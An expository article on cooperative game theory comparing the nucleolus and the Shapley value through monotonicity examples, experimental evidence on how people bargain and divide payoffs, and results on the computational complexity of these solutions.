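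The rules reflect different ideas of what is fair between two people. The garment rule starts from concessions, which makes sense if a creditor has no right to money she does not claim. Someone who thinks that each unit of debt deserves the same return will reject that starting point, and consistency gives no reason to accept it. The garment rule is most distinctive in how it treats gains and losses. When the estate is less than half the total debt, it equalises awards, but gives no one more than half her claim. When the estate is more than half, it equalises losses, but makes no one lose more than half her claim. Aumann and Maschler connect this to a Talmudic principle that "more than half is like the whole", and suggest that creditors who recover less than half think about what they get, while those who recover more think about what they have lost. Researchers have since used the rule in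 federated learning, in which several parties train a model together.

Turning the claims into a coalitional game also rules out proportional division before any axiom is applied. With an estate of 100, no coalition smaller than N can secure anything, whether the claims are 100, 200 and 300 or 100 each. The two problems produce the same game, so every solution in this family must divide both estates the same way. Proportional division gives the first creditor 16⅔ in the first case and 33⅓ in the second, because it counts the part of a debt that exceeds the estate.

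## The objection from monotonicity and contribution

Under the Talmudic rule, no creditor's award shrinks when the estate grows, but in other games the nucleolus can reduce a player's payoff when the only change is that a coalition containing that player has become more productive. This is the most serious objection to the nucleolus as a rule of fairness, and it applies to every rule that always chooses from the core.

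Two conditions make the objection precise. A solution that gives a single division is aggregate monotonic if raising v(N), with every other worth unchanged, never reduces what any player receives. It is coalitionally monotonic if raising the worth of any one coalition S, with the others unchanged, never reduces what any member of S receives. The second condition implies the first, because S can be N. In a group that shares costs, aggregate monotonicity means that nobody's bill goes down when a joint water plant runs over budget.

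### A bonus that costs someone money

Suppose player 4 owns a workshop. Players 1, 2 and 3 can each earn 10 by working in it and nothing without it, so all four together earn 30. The nucleolus is (5, 5, 5, 15). The workers then find a way to save time when all three are present, which raises v(N) to 32 and changes nothing else. The nucleolus becomes (6, 6, 6, 14), so the owner loses 1 because the group earns 2 more.

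The largest excesses in this game are those of each worker alone and of the group made up of everyone else. The two are equal when the worker gets half of what the others would lose without him. That loss has risen from 10 to 12, so each worker gets 1 more. The three workers together get 3 more, but the total to share has risen by only 2, so the owner gets 1 less. Each worker's share includes half of the full bonus because any one of them could destroy it by leaving.

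The game comes from Mirás Calvo, Quinteiro Sandomingo and Sánchez-Rodríguez (2021), *Considerations on the aggregate monotonicity of the nucleolus and the core-center*, with all amounts multiplied by 20. It is convex both before and after the change. Hokari (2000), in *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games*, had already shown that the nucleolus can fail aggregate monotonicity in convex games with as few as four players. It never fails with three players, and Mirás Calvo and colleagues confirm this by deriving an explicit formula. They also prove that the centre of gravity of the core, another natural way to choose a single core division, is not aggregate monotonic in the workshop game.

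Nimrod Megiddo found the first example in 1974, in a game with nine players. Britvin and Tarashnina, in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, recalculate it. The nucleolus is (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) when v(N) is 12. When v(N) rises to 13, player 6's pay falls to 1.89, and everybody else gets more. The reason lies in a few coalitions that tie for the largest excess:

1. The groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} are among them. They divide up all the players, so the nucleolus gives each group a third of the additional 1.
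2. Players 4 and 5 each form such a coalition with each of players 1, 2 and 3, and these pairs must gain at least a third too. At least one of players 1, 2 and 3 gains no more than 1/9, so players 4 and 5 must each gain at least 2/9.
3. Players 4 and 5 therefore gain at least 4/9 together. Their group has gained only 3/9, so player 6 must lose at least 1/9.

Britvin and Tarashnina also raise the worth of the pair {4, 7} alone, from 2 to 7. Player 7's payoff rises from 1 to 2.07, but player 4's falls from 2 to 1.81.

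### No rule in the core escapes

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, used two five-player games to show that replacing the nucleolus with another rule for choosing a point in the core cannot guarantee coalitional monotonicity. A coalition missing from the table earns as much as the best listed coalition inside it, or nothing if it contains none.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
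| v(35) | 3 | 3 |
| v(123) | 3 | 3 |
| v(134) | 9 | 9 |
| v(245) | 9 | 9 |
| v(1245) | 9 | 12 |
| v(12345) | 11 | 12 |
| Only core division | (0, 1, 2, 7, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 6, 3) |

Each player belongs to exactly three of the five smaller coalitions, so the payments to these coalitions add up to 3 × 11 = 33 before the change. Their worths also add up to 33. A core division must therefore pay each coalition exactly its worth, and only (0, 1, 2, 7, 1) does so. After the change both totals are 36, and again only one division is in the core.

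Players 2 and 4 belong to both of the coalitions that became more productive, yet each loses 1. Coalitional monotonicity can be applied one coalition at a time by raising v(N) first and then v(1245). Neither step should lower player 4's payoff, but it falls from 7 to 6 under any rule that always selects from the core. Adding players who contribute nothing extends the result to larger groups.

Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, proved that the conflict already arises with four players. With three players, infinitely many coalitionally monotonic rules stay in the core.

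The four-glove market shows the conflict. Suppose player 3, who owns one of the two right gloves, finds another right glove. Players 1, 2 and 3 can now make two pairs without player 4, so v(123) rises from 1 to 2. No other worth changes, because every other coalition either does not include player 3 or has too few left gloves to use the extra right one.

There are now three right gloves and only two left ones. In the core, players 1, 2 and 3 must get the full 2, because they can make both pairs without player 4, who therefore gets nothing. Players 1 and 2 can each make a pair with player 4, so each must get at least 1. The only core division, and therefore the nucleolus, is (1, 1, 0, 0). Bringing a second glove has cut player 3's pay under the nucleolus from 1/2 to 0, and she would do better to throw that glove away.

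A coalitionally monotonic rule that stays in the core must therefore give player 3 nothing in the original market, so it must choose (1, 1, 0, 0) there. If player 1 finds an extra left glove instead, the same reasoning requires the rule to choose (0, 0, 1, 1) in the original market, and no rule can choose both.

Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, uses the same market, with the worths multiplied by 12, to rule out a weaker condition. The condition requires a rule to protect a player only when some core division of the new game gives that player at least as much as some core division of the old one. Player 3 is still protected, since she gets 0 at one end of the original core, so the contradiction remains.

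Replacing the core with the bargaining set does not help. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove that with four or more players no rule that always chooses from Davis and Maschler's bargaining set is coalitionally monotonic. In both glove markets the bargaining set equals the core, so the argument about the core applies to it too. For larger groups, they add players whose presence makes every coalition except the full group worthless, and show that the bargaining set gives these players nothing.

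Their theorem covers the kernel and the nucleolus, and it allows for rules that select several divisions. For every division selected before the change, such a rule must select some division afterwards that gives each member of S at least as much. The core as a whole fails even this test, because after player 3's discovery it has no division that gives her 1/2. Mas-Colell's larger bargaining set also fails as a whole, though Izquierdo and Rafels leave open whether some selection from it could pass the test.

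Under the nucleolus, a coalition S never receives less in total when only v(S) rises, because its complaint has become stronger. Players 1, 2 and 3 together go from 1.5 to 2 after the discovery. The unfairness is in how the nucleolus divides the total among the members, because the one responsible for the improvement can end up worse off than before.

### Pay for what a player adds

The Shapley value has none of these problems. After player 3's discovery, it changes from 1/2 for each player to (7/12, 7/12, 7/12, 1/4), so each member of the coalition that gained receives a little more. In the workshop, it divides the bonus equally and raises the owner's pay from 15 to 15.5.

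Young (1982) proved a much stronger result in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*. A rule is strongly monotonic if a player never receives less when each of his marginal contributions rises or stays the same. This must hold however many coalitions' worths change at once, and even if the total falls. The Shapley value is the only strongly monotonic rule that distributes exactly v(N) and treats players symmetrically. Strong monotonicity, which has an obvious connection to reward, replaces Shapley's condition on adding games together.

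Strong monotonicity implies that a player's payoff depends only on his own marginal contributions. The proof uses this to split a game into pieces. The three-player glove market has three: players 1 and 3 earn 1 when both are present, players 2 and 3 earn 1 when both are present, and all three lose 1 when they are all present, because they have only one right glove.

1. Keep only the deduction. All three players are in the same position, so each gets −1/3.
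2. Add the piece for players 1 and 3. Player 2's contributions don't change, so he still gets −1/3. The total is now 0, which leaves 1/3 for players 1 and 3. They are interchangeable, so each gets 1/6.
3. Add the piece for players 2 and 3. Player 1's contributions don't change, so he still gets 1/6. By the same argument player 2 gets 1/6, and player 3 gets the remaining 2/3.

These are the Shapley payoffs. The intermediate games here are not superadditive, but Young arranges the pieces so that the theorem holds even if one considers only superadditive games.

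Basteck and Huettner (2023) give a related result based on manipulation. They require that a coalition cannot raise its members' total pay by lowering its own worth, and that it cannot do so by shifting worth among the smaller coalitions inside it. Only the Shapley value meets both requirements while paying out v(N), treating players symmetrically and giving nothing to a player who contributes nothing. The nucleolus meets the first requirement but fails the second.

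### Contribution and bargaining power

The drawback of strong monotonicity is that the Shapley value can lie outside the core, as it does in the three-player glove market. The Shapley value gives player 1 a positive share because he completes a pair in one order of arrival, while the core gives him nothing because player 2 is available to complete the pair instead. No core division gives player i more than v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the amount by which the total would fall if that player left, and for player 1 this is zero.

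Player 3's advantage depends on the other two being substitutes. If player 2 lost his glove, the nucleolus would give players 1 and 3 half each, even though player 3 would still supply the same glove. A defender of the Shapley value can fairly say that a rule that cuts player 1's share from 1/2 to 0 when a rival appears rewards him for his bargaining position rather than his contribution.

But the Shapley value is based on largely hypothetical contributions, since they depend on orders of arrival that never happened. It also gives players 1 and 3 a total of 5/6, so somebody has to stop them from leaving to earn 1 together. A firm can enforce such a division when it splits a bonus among employees, but independent traders have no reason to accept it unless they already agree that player 2 deserves a share.

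In a passage that Izquierdo and Rafels quote, Maschler says that someone who considers monotonicity essential, for example because it gives people incentives, should sometimes discard the core. He adds that in this case "the nucleolus is not a solution concept that you should recommend".

### How much can be saved

Aggregate monotonicity, unlike coalitional monotonicity, is compatible with the core. The per-capita nucleolus, which divides each excess by the size of the coalition, stays in the core and divides any increase in v(N) equally. In the workshop, it gives (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 22.5) before the bonus and (3, 3, 3, 23) after it. Calleja, Rafels and Tijs (2012), in *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games*, prove that a symmetric rule can stay in the core and satisfy aggregate monotonicity while giving each player at least their stand-alone worth, and exactly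 that worth to anyone who adds only that much to every coalition.

Even in convex games, the per-capita nucleolus can still lower a player's pay when smaller coalitions he belongs to improve. Arin gives an example with six players, in which no coalition earns anything without player 1. Any five players who include him earn 4, and all six earn 10. The per-capita nucleolus is (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If the earnings of players 1 to 5 rise from 4 to 8 and the total for all six rises to 12, the game remains convex, but player 1's pay falls to about 4.10. Players 2 to 5 rise to 1.81 each, and player 6 falls to 0.67. Player 1 loses almost a fifth of his pay, although he belongs to both coalitions that improved.

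The conflict does not arise in some classes of games. In convex games, the Shapley value is in the core, so a group can have both stability and strong monotonicity, though not with the nucleolus. Arin and Feltkamp (2012), in *Coalitional games*, construct monotonic core rules for games that have a core and a veto player, someone without whom no coalition earns anything. The three-player glove market is such a game. Iñarra and colleagues describe a variant of the nucleolus by Arin and Katsev that splits each coalition's excess unequally among its members. In 2019 it was the only known core rule that was coalitionally monotonic both in convex games and in a class of games with a veto player.

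In other classes of games, the nucleolus equals the Shapley value, so it has the same monotonicity as long as the game stays in the class. Iñarra and colleagues list several such classes, including the problems of dividing a traveller's costs among the sponsors who invited him and dividing a firm's assets between the firm and its creditors when the firm can pay them all in full.

Monotonicity may also not always be desirable. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) use a simple four-player game to show that even aggregate monotonicity is unappealing in some economic settings. They argue that whether a solution should be monotonic depends on the context from which the game arises. The example of the extra right glove supports a similar point about coalitional monotonicity. Producers sometimes lose money by producing more, and a theory meant to predict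 prices should allow for that.

The objection is also weaker for a division that happens only once. Monotonicity compares two games, and heirs who divide a fixed estate face only one. Young himself recommends the Shapley value particularly when the underlying game is changing, as in allocating costs. This reply works only if nobody could have changed the worths beforehand. A workshop owner who knows that the nucleolus will divide the earnings has a reason to prevent the improvement that would bring in 2 more, even if the division will never be repeated.

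### When new members join

A related problem is that a group's existing members may lose when someone new joins. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* studies this problem for insurers, governments and other institutions that pool their risks. A catastrophe pool may reduce its total cost by admitting another country, but its existing members have a reason to refuse if the new terms make them worse off.

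The test is whether one can specify a division for every possible coalition so that nobody's pay falls as the coalition grows. Sprumont introduced such plans in 1990 as population monotonic allocation schemes. They are more demanding than the core. Each coalition divides its whole worth among its members, who must get at least as much in the full group, so the full group's division is always in the core.

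The four-glove market has no such scheme. Without player 4, there are two left gloves and one right glove, so player 3 must get the full 1 and keep it when player 4 joins. Without player 2, there is one left glove and two right gloves, so player 1 must get 1 and keep it when player 2 joins. By the same argument, players 2 and 4 must also get 1 each. The four payoffs add up to 4, but the full group has only 2 to divide.

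In a convex game, recalculating the Shapley value when someone joins never lowers an existing member's payoff. In any order of arrival, a newcomer can only enlarge the group that an existing member joins, and in a convex game a larger group never reduces what that member adds. The nucleolus can lower an existing member's payoff even in a convex game. In the workshop before the bonus, the owner gets 15 of the 30. If a fourth worker joins who can also earn 10 there, and the full group of five earns an extra 6, the total is 46. The nucleolus then gives each worker 8 and cuts the owner's pay to 14, while the Shapley value raises it to 21.2.

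Risk-sharing games always have a core when the members are risk-averse, but they need not be convex. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* reports that neither the Shapley value nor the nucleolus generally protects existing members in these games. It proposes dividing the savings in proportion to the cost of the risk each member brings, or by the prices that a market among the members would produce. Each rule protects existing members under certain conditions on how the risks are related, but not always, and one may succeed where the other fails. Their practical advantage is that a pool can write either rule into its founding contract without knowing who will apply later.

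## How people divide payoffs in experiments

Researchers have tested the solutions in two kinds of laboratory experiments. In bargaining experiments, the subjects are the players and try to earn as much as they can, so the results test how well the solutions predict what players get. In division experiments, a subject with nothing at stake divides money among other people, so the results test how well the solutions describe what people consider fair.

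Most of these experiments have three players, which is too few to distinguish the kernel from the nucleolus in a superadditive game, or the bargaining set from the core when the core is non-empty.

### Bargaining over a pair of shoes

Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published the earliest experiment in 1954, in which groups of four to seven people bargained face to face. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) recounts that these players often split their earnings equally and that powerful players rarely took advantage of their position.

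In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) ran the glove market as an experiment with shoes. One player owned a right shoe, each of the others owned a left shoe, and a pair sold for 100 points. The bargaining set, kernel and nucleolus all assign the full 100 points to the owner of the right shoe, whether he trades with one other player or with the whole group.

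The subjects were 250 male students who took part for course credit in groups of three to seven. Partitions hid them from one another, and they bargained by filling in slips that named their partners and proposed a division. Half of the groups could also send written messages. Each group reached at least ten agreements. Everybody kept the same role throughout, and nobody knew when the bargaining would end. The table gives the right-shoe owner's average payoff.

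| Players | Without messages | With messages | Shapley value | Bargaining set, kernel and nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 100 |

Across both conditions, the owner in a three-player group averaged 63 points. This is 37 points less than the bargaining set, kernel and nucleolus give him, but only 4 less than his Shapley value. An equal split would have given him 50 points with one partner or 33 with two.

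The core's prediction is much more accurate when there are many left shoes and their owners cannot send messages. In seven-player groups without messages, the right-shoe owner's average payoff rose from 73 points in the first round to 99.6 in the tenth. Competition among the left-shoe owners seems to work as the theory describes, but it takes several rounds. When players could send messages, the right-shoe owner's payoff did not rise significantly over the rounds.

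One explanation is that messages helped the weaker players hold out together for a larger share, like the cartels that the stable set allows. If so, these players seldom split the payoff from a single agreement, since only 17 of the 500 agreements included the whole group.

In an earlier study of the three-player game, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, Murnighan and Roth (1977) compared six combinations of messages and information. The strong player averaged about 65 points, but tended to get less when players could send messages or when the experimenters announced how each agreement divided the points. Over all six conditions, the results were close to the Shapley value.

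The 1977 study also found that subsolutions, a more general class than stable sets, described the players' behaviour better. If any division dominates one in a subsolution, another division in the subsolution must dominate it in turn, but a subsolution need not dominate every division outside it.

Maschler concluded from experiments he ran in Israel in the early 1960s that a coalition's worth can understate its power, because it leaves out what the members can prevent others from earning. For example, two left shoes are worth nothing, but their owners can stop the owner of the right shoe from earning anything.

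### How the rules affect the outcome

Kahan and Rapoport (1984), in *Theories of Coalition Formation*, counted more than 200 articles on coalition experiments from the previous 25 years, most of them based on a board game or a mock political convention. They caution that an experiment can test a theory only as far as it meets the theory's assumptions, and cite work by Komorita and Meek in which the same convention game supported different theories depending on what the players knew and how they could communicate.

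The shoe experiment has a problem as a test of the bargaining set, which describes an argument in which one player threatens to leave and another replies. In the groups without messages, players could only send and accept offers.

In two experiments on three-party bargaining, *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining* found that talk about fairness moved payoffs towards an equal division, while talk about competition moved them away from it. The results were the same whether the players raised these subjects themselves or the experimenters introduced them beforehand.

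The order of moves can also affect how people divide payoffs. Rogna (2019) surveys theoretical models in *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols* in which even minor changes to the procedure alter the payoffs and determine whether everyone cooperates. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023, last revised 2025) compare more and less structured procedures in *An experimental Nash program* and note that mechanisms designed to produce good outcomes have proved fragile in coalition experiments.

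Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, tested a procedure in which players can hand their power to one of the group, an agent who then divides the coalition's earnings. Groups of three played the game 40 times, and the players differed in strength because some pairs could earn more than others.

In a single round, the strongest player often chose a division close to the Shapley value and the nucleolus. But over all the rounds, the players' total payoffs differed little, and equal division was the best prediction for about 80% of the groups. Players tended to vote out selfish agents and to answer aggressive demands with their own. An agent who took his full nucleolus share could therefore lose the chance to divide the money again.

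Reinhard Selten, who worked on this experiment, had earlier proposed a theory of three-person bargaining based on equal shares. In his theory, players work out the least they should accept by considering equal divisions of what the available coalitions can earn. The theory predicts a range of payoffs, known as equal-division bounds.

Players also respond to numbers that don't affect what any coalition is worth. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* used a game in which three transport companies can carry 4, 3 and 2 tons and a coalition needs to carry 5. Any two companies can carry that much, so this is the majority game and the players have identical positions. Yet *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) confirmed in a laboratory and on two online platforms that coalitions often leave out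 the player with the most resources. Strong players claim a larger share, and weak players expect this and form coalitions with each other.

*Too Big to Prevail* found in another experiment that a player's strength can also be a disadvantage if partners can renegotiate after forming a coalition. If the others expect a strong partner to renegotiate the split, they have a reason to choose someone weaker.

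The stakes in such studies are usually small. The transport game had 242 groups of three, a large sample for this literature, but participants were paid between £2.50 and £5.00, and their bargaining affected at most £2.50 of that. People may give up a few pence to avoid an argument when they would not give up a month's wages. Most subjects are also new to the game, although *Coalition Formation by Sophisticated Players* (1979) set out to compare experienced players with naive ones.

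### Predictions and principles

A solution can be fair even if it fails to predict how people divide payoffs, because people trying to earn as much as possible may not be trying to be fair.

Murnighan and Roth told the players in the shoe experiment to maximise their earnings. In four rounds, the right-shoe owner demanded very little, in one case only 1 of the 100 points. Murnighan and Roth replaced these rounds with later ones because the demands did not seem to follow the instructions. Replacing them makes sense in a test of self-interested bargaining, but it could remove the behaviour that a researcher studying fairness would want to see.

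A good prediction does not show that a division is fair either. The seven-player groups without messages ended up almost exactly at the nucleolus, with the right-shoe owner taking nearly everything. This is evidence that isolated sellers undercut one another, but not that they deserve nothing.

Bargaining experiments can still matter to someone choosing a fair rule. If players will not keep to a division voluntarily, the group needs a way to enforce it, and the experiments give some idea of how strongly players will be tempted to break it.

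### Impartial dividers

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people to divide money among three recipients in each of seven games. The dividers received a dollar for every decision, whatever they chose. No recipient could earn anything alone.

In the first version of the experiment, the recipients answered quiz questions to earn objects such as shoes and bicycle parts, which had value only in combination. In the second version, they received the same objects at random. The third version described three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio.

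In one of the games about musicians, the trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 $600, and musicians 2 and 3 $400.

| Division | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Average choice | $373.50 | $295.90 | $230.60 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 |
| Nucleolus | $500 | $300 | $100 |

The nucleolus is the only core division here, so the bargaining set and kernel give the same division. On average, the dividers rewarded musician 1 for being a more valuable partner, but by much less than these solutions prescribe. Musicians 1 and 2 received about $669 together, although they could have earned $800 without musician 3.

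A simple formula fitted the average choices in all seven games:

payoff = equal share + δ × (Shapley value − equal share).

The weight δ was 0.37 in both versions with objects and 0.61 in the version with musicians. With δ = 0.61, musician 1 would get 300 + 0.61 × 100 = $361, fairly close to the actual average.

The mixture of equal split and Shapley value was also the best fit for 94%, 92% and 88% of individual dividers in the three versions, compared with 4%, 6% and 8% for the nucleolus. Dutta and Ray's egalitarian solution best fit the rest.

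The mixture has an advantage in this comparison because its weight can vary from person to person. To check whether this mattered, de Clippel and Rozen allowed only four weights, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and every person's best-fitting solution stayed the same. But this is not strong support for the Shapley value by itself, because a weight of 1, which gives exactly the Shapley value, was best for only 5%, 11% and 20% of the dividers, compared with about 38%, 51% and 20% for a weight of 0, which gives an equal split.

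In four of the games, the Shapley value lies halfway between the equal split and the nucleolus. Mixing the equal split with the nucleolus therefore fits these games as well as mixing it with the Shapley value, provided the nucleolus gets half the weight that the Shapley value would. The Shapley mixture fits the other games better. In one of them, the first two recipients can earn $60 together and the third adds nothing, so the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give the third nothing. In the quiz version of this game, the nucleolus mixture would give the third recipient about $16 and the Shapley mixture $12.60. The actual average was $11.34.

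Another comparison uses the glove market with a prize of $40. If the total for all three recipients rises to $70 and the other worths stay the same, the nucleolus changes from (40, 0, 0) to (40, 15, 15), so the recipient in the right-glove owner's position gains nothing. In the quiz version, the average division chosen changed from (17.70, 11.42, 10.88) to (27.71, 21.57, 20.72), a gain of about $10 for each recipient. The per-capita nucleolus also shares the increase equally, but it gives the right-glove owner the entire $40 before the increase.

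Impartial dividers, who had nothing to gain, gave the right-glove owner 44% of the prize in the quiz version, 46% in the random version and 54% in the musician version. When players bargained for themselves in the three-player shoe game, the player in the same position got 58% with messages and 68% without. So the impartial dividers thought the stronger player should get more than a third, but less than he usually won by bargaining.

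### Which principles people follow

The next table shows how often the dividers' choices satisfied four conditions. The first two rows leave out equal splits, and the third leaves out people who split equally in both of the games compared. Ranges show the lowest and highest results across games or comparisons.

| Condition | Quiz | Random objects | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable recipients get the same, within a small margin | 57–82% | 63–78% | 73–90% |
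| A recipient who contributes more gets more | 31–86% | 35–85% | 78–97% |
| Members of coalitions whose worths rise get more | 57–76% | 67–69% | 71–74% |
| A recipient who contributes nothing gets nothing | 35% | 30% | 27% |

The last condition is the one people most clearly reject, since most dividers gave something to the recipient who contributed nothing. This is a problem for the nucleolus as well as the Shapley value, because when the core is not empty, every solution that stays inside it gives such a player nothing.

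The support for equal treatment comes partly from how de Clippel and Rozen selected their data. They wanted to study people who accept equal division among three interchangeable recipients, so they excluded 12 people who divided the money unequally in that game.

Some people chose the nucleolus when it was less extreme. In one of the musician games, 21 of the 85 dividers chose the nucleolus, ($300, $100, $100). Only five of these 21 chose it in the musicians' version of the glove market, where it gives two musicians nothing. The other 16 may think that a strong bargaining position deserves a reward but doesn't justify leaving somebody with nothing.

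It made almost no difference whether the recipients had earned their objects or received them at random. This might mean that people do not care whether a contribution comes from effort or luck. But the dividers never saw the quiz or learned how hard it was, so they may have thought the earned objects were a matter of luck too.

### When players can earn money alone

d'Eon and Larson extended the experiment to games in which players can earn something by themselves. They asked online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three characters who had played a video game together. After removing careless answers, they had 75 participants for 11 games and 74 for another 17.

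People gave much more weight to what each character could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In one game, character A could earn 10 alone, while B and C could earn nothing alone. A and B could earn 40 together, A and C could earn 10, and B and C could earn 20. All the gains from cooperation come from pairs, so the Shapley value and the nucleolus are both (25, 25, 10). A and B get equal shares because A earns more alone but B adds more when working with C. But most of the participants' divisions lay between an equal split and giving everything to A.

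Mixtures of the equal split and the Shapley value therefore do not explain these results well. d'Eon and Larson also tried a broader family of solutions, in which the fraction of their marginal contribution that players keep depends on how many people are already present. Even with errors totalling 10 gold pieces allowed in each game, this family fit only 40% of participants, and most of those had split equally every time.

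They did not test the nucleolus, but one of their games shows how hard it can be to infer a principle from a choice. One player could earn 40 alone, the others could earn 10 each, and any pair or all three together could earn 60. The only imputation is (40, 10, 10), so it is the nucleolus, and 14 of the 75 participants chose something close to it. Those participants may have just given each player what that player could earn alone. At least 25 chose the equal split, which is the pre-nucleolus, but they probably did not get there by comparing excesses.

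The results for individual axioms were clearer:

- Interchangeable players received the same amount in 87% of divisions.
- A player who never contributed less than another received at least as much in 89% of divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second.
- A player who contributed nothing received nothing in only 11% of divisions.
- Shapley's condition on adding games held in 58% of comparisons, mostly because of people who always split equally.

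The results also gave some support to coalitional monotonicity. In one pair of games, only one player's stand-alone worth rose, and 97% of participants gave that player at least as much as before. In another, only the worth of a two-player coalition rose, and 77% gave both members at least as much as before.

How the experimenters presented the games may have influenced these answers. Participants saw a table of what every combination of players could earn, and the amounts for single players are the easiest to turn into a division. The story may have mattered too, since one participant said that people who play such games together usually split their loot equally. d'Eon and Larson suggest that framing the game as a merger between companies, or having people divide a loss instead of a reward, might lead to more calculated choices. In the earlier experiment, dividers with economics-related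 majors put more weight on the Shapley value, possibly because of their coursework.

Neither division experiment tested consistency. To test it, researchers would have to ask people to divide a total among a group, then pay some members their shares and ask how the rest should divide what remains. They would also have to explain what the remaining members could earn with the help of those who had left, and the answers might depend on that explanation.

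## Computing and estimating the solutions

Participants in these experiments divided money among three recipients and could read every coalition's worth from a short table. With 50 players, the table would have more than a quadrillion entries, and each additional player would double its length. Nobody could write down such a table or rank the excesses in it.

Large games usually have a shorter description. The income from the roads between 50 cities takes 1,225 numbers, one for each pair of cities, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers for the pairs within it. Computer scientists ask whether one can find a solution from such a description without going through all the coalitions. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it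 would give fast methods for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### Where the solutions are hard to compute

Faigle, Kern and Kuipers proved in 1998 that computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in spanning-tree games. The players in such a game might be houses that need connecting to a water main, and a coalition's cost is that of the cheapest network connecting its members to the main. The nucleolus is hard to compute even though the cheapest network for any one coalition is easy to find. As Meinhardt recounts, their proof starts from the minimum cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets from a list that together include every item. A fast method for computing the nucleolus would also solve that problem quickly.

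Elkind and co-authors proved that computing the nucleolus is also NP-hard in weighted voting games, where a coalition wins a prize of 1 if its members' votes reach a quota. Even the least core is hard to find in these games. To see why, suppose the votes add up to 2K and the quota is K.

- If the players can split into two groups with exactly K votes each, both groups win. They have only 1 to share, so one of them gets at most 1/2 and has an excess of at least 1/2.
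- If no such split exists, every winning coalition has more than K votes. Paying players in proportion to their votes then gives every winning coalition more than 1/2, so every excess is below 1/2.

Knowing the smallest possible largest excess is therefore enough to determine whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. When they are small, as with seats in a parliament, methods whose running time grows with the numbers themselves are fast enough.

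Checking a proposed division can be harder than finding one. In Deng and Papadimitriou's games, where each pair of players has a weight, the pre-nucleolus equals the Shapley value and takes only a few additions to compute. Some weights may be negative, because some pairs work badly together. One coalition with a positive excess is enough to show that a division of such a game is outside the core, although finding that coalition may take a long search. Testing for the kernel requires the exact maximum surpluses, which take a series of such searches. Testing for the bargaining set requires a search for a counter-objection to every possible objection, so each step of one search contains another. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008; journal version 2011), by Greco and co-authors, proves that the three tests are complete for successively higher complexity classes: coNP,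 Δ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. This weakens the argument that anyone can check a kernel division one pair at a time, because each pair's test may be hard.

The stable set is even harder to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou pointed out that its existence may be undecidable, meaning that there might be no procedure, however slow, that always determines whether a game has one. One obstacle is that domination relates uncountably many imputations, as *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* notes, so a computer cannot try all the possible sets. Results are firmer for matching without money, which has finitely many outcomes. In the roommate problem, finding a stable set or reporting that there is none is co-NP-hard, according to *Internal Closedness and von Neumann-Morgenstern Stability in Matching Theory* (2022). A fast method for that task would therefore give a fast method for every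 yes-or-no question in NP. In two-sided markets, by contrast, the stable set is unique and can be constructed.

### Games with fast methods

A method can avoid listing all the coalitions if it can quickly find the most dissatisfied one. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*. Suppose that for any division in the least core, one can quickly find the coalition with the largest excess among those whose payments are not yet settled. Then, under two milder conditions, the whole sequence of linear programs for the nucleolus can be solved in polynomial time.

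Lu and colleagues apply this to networks in which each player owns a link, and a coalition's worth is the amount of traffic it can send from a source to a destination. Some links are public, so any coalition can use them. If every link carries one unit, finding the most dissatisfied coalition amounts to finding the cheapest flow through the network, where using a link costs what its owner is paid and each delivered unit earns 1. Good algorithms for this have existed for decades. Earlier work on networks with public links covered only games with a core, but their method doesn't need one. If links have different capacities, however, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard even without public links.

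Matching games, where players earn money in pairs, have a similar boundary between easy and hard cases. Each player can have one partner, so a coalition is worth the most its members can earn by pairing up. If every pair gets at least its worth and nobody gets a negative amount, every larger coalition gets at least its worth too. With 50 players, the core depends on at most 1,225 pairs instead of a quadrillion coalitions. Aziz and Csáji (2026), in *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games*, report that the nucleolus takes about n⁴ steps to compute in assignment games, where buyers pair with sellers, and polynomial time in all matching games. If players can have up to three partners, just checking whether a given division is the nucleolus is NP-hard, even when every partnership is worth the same.

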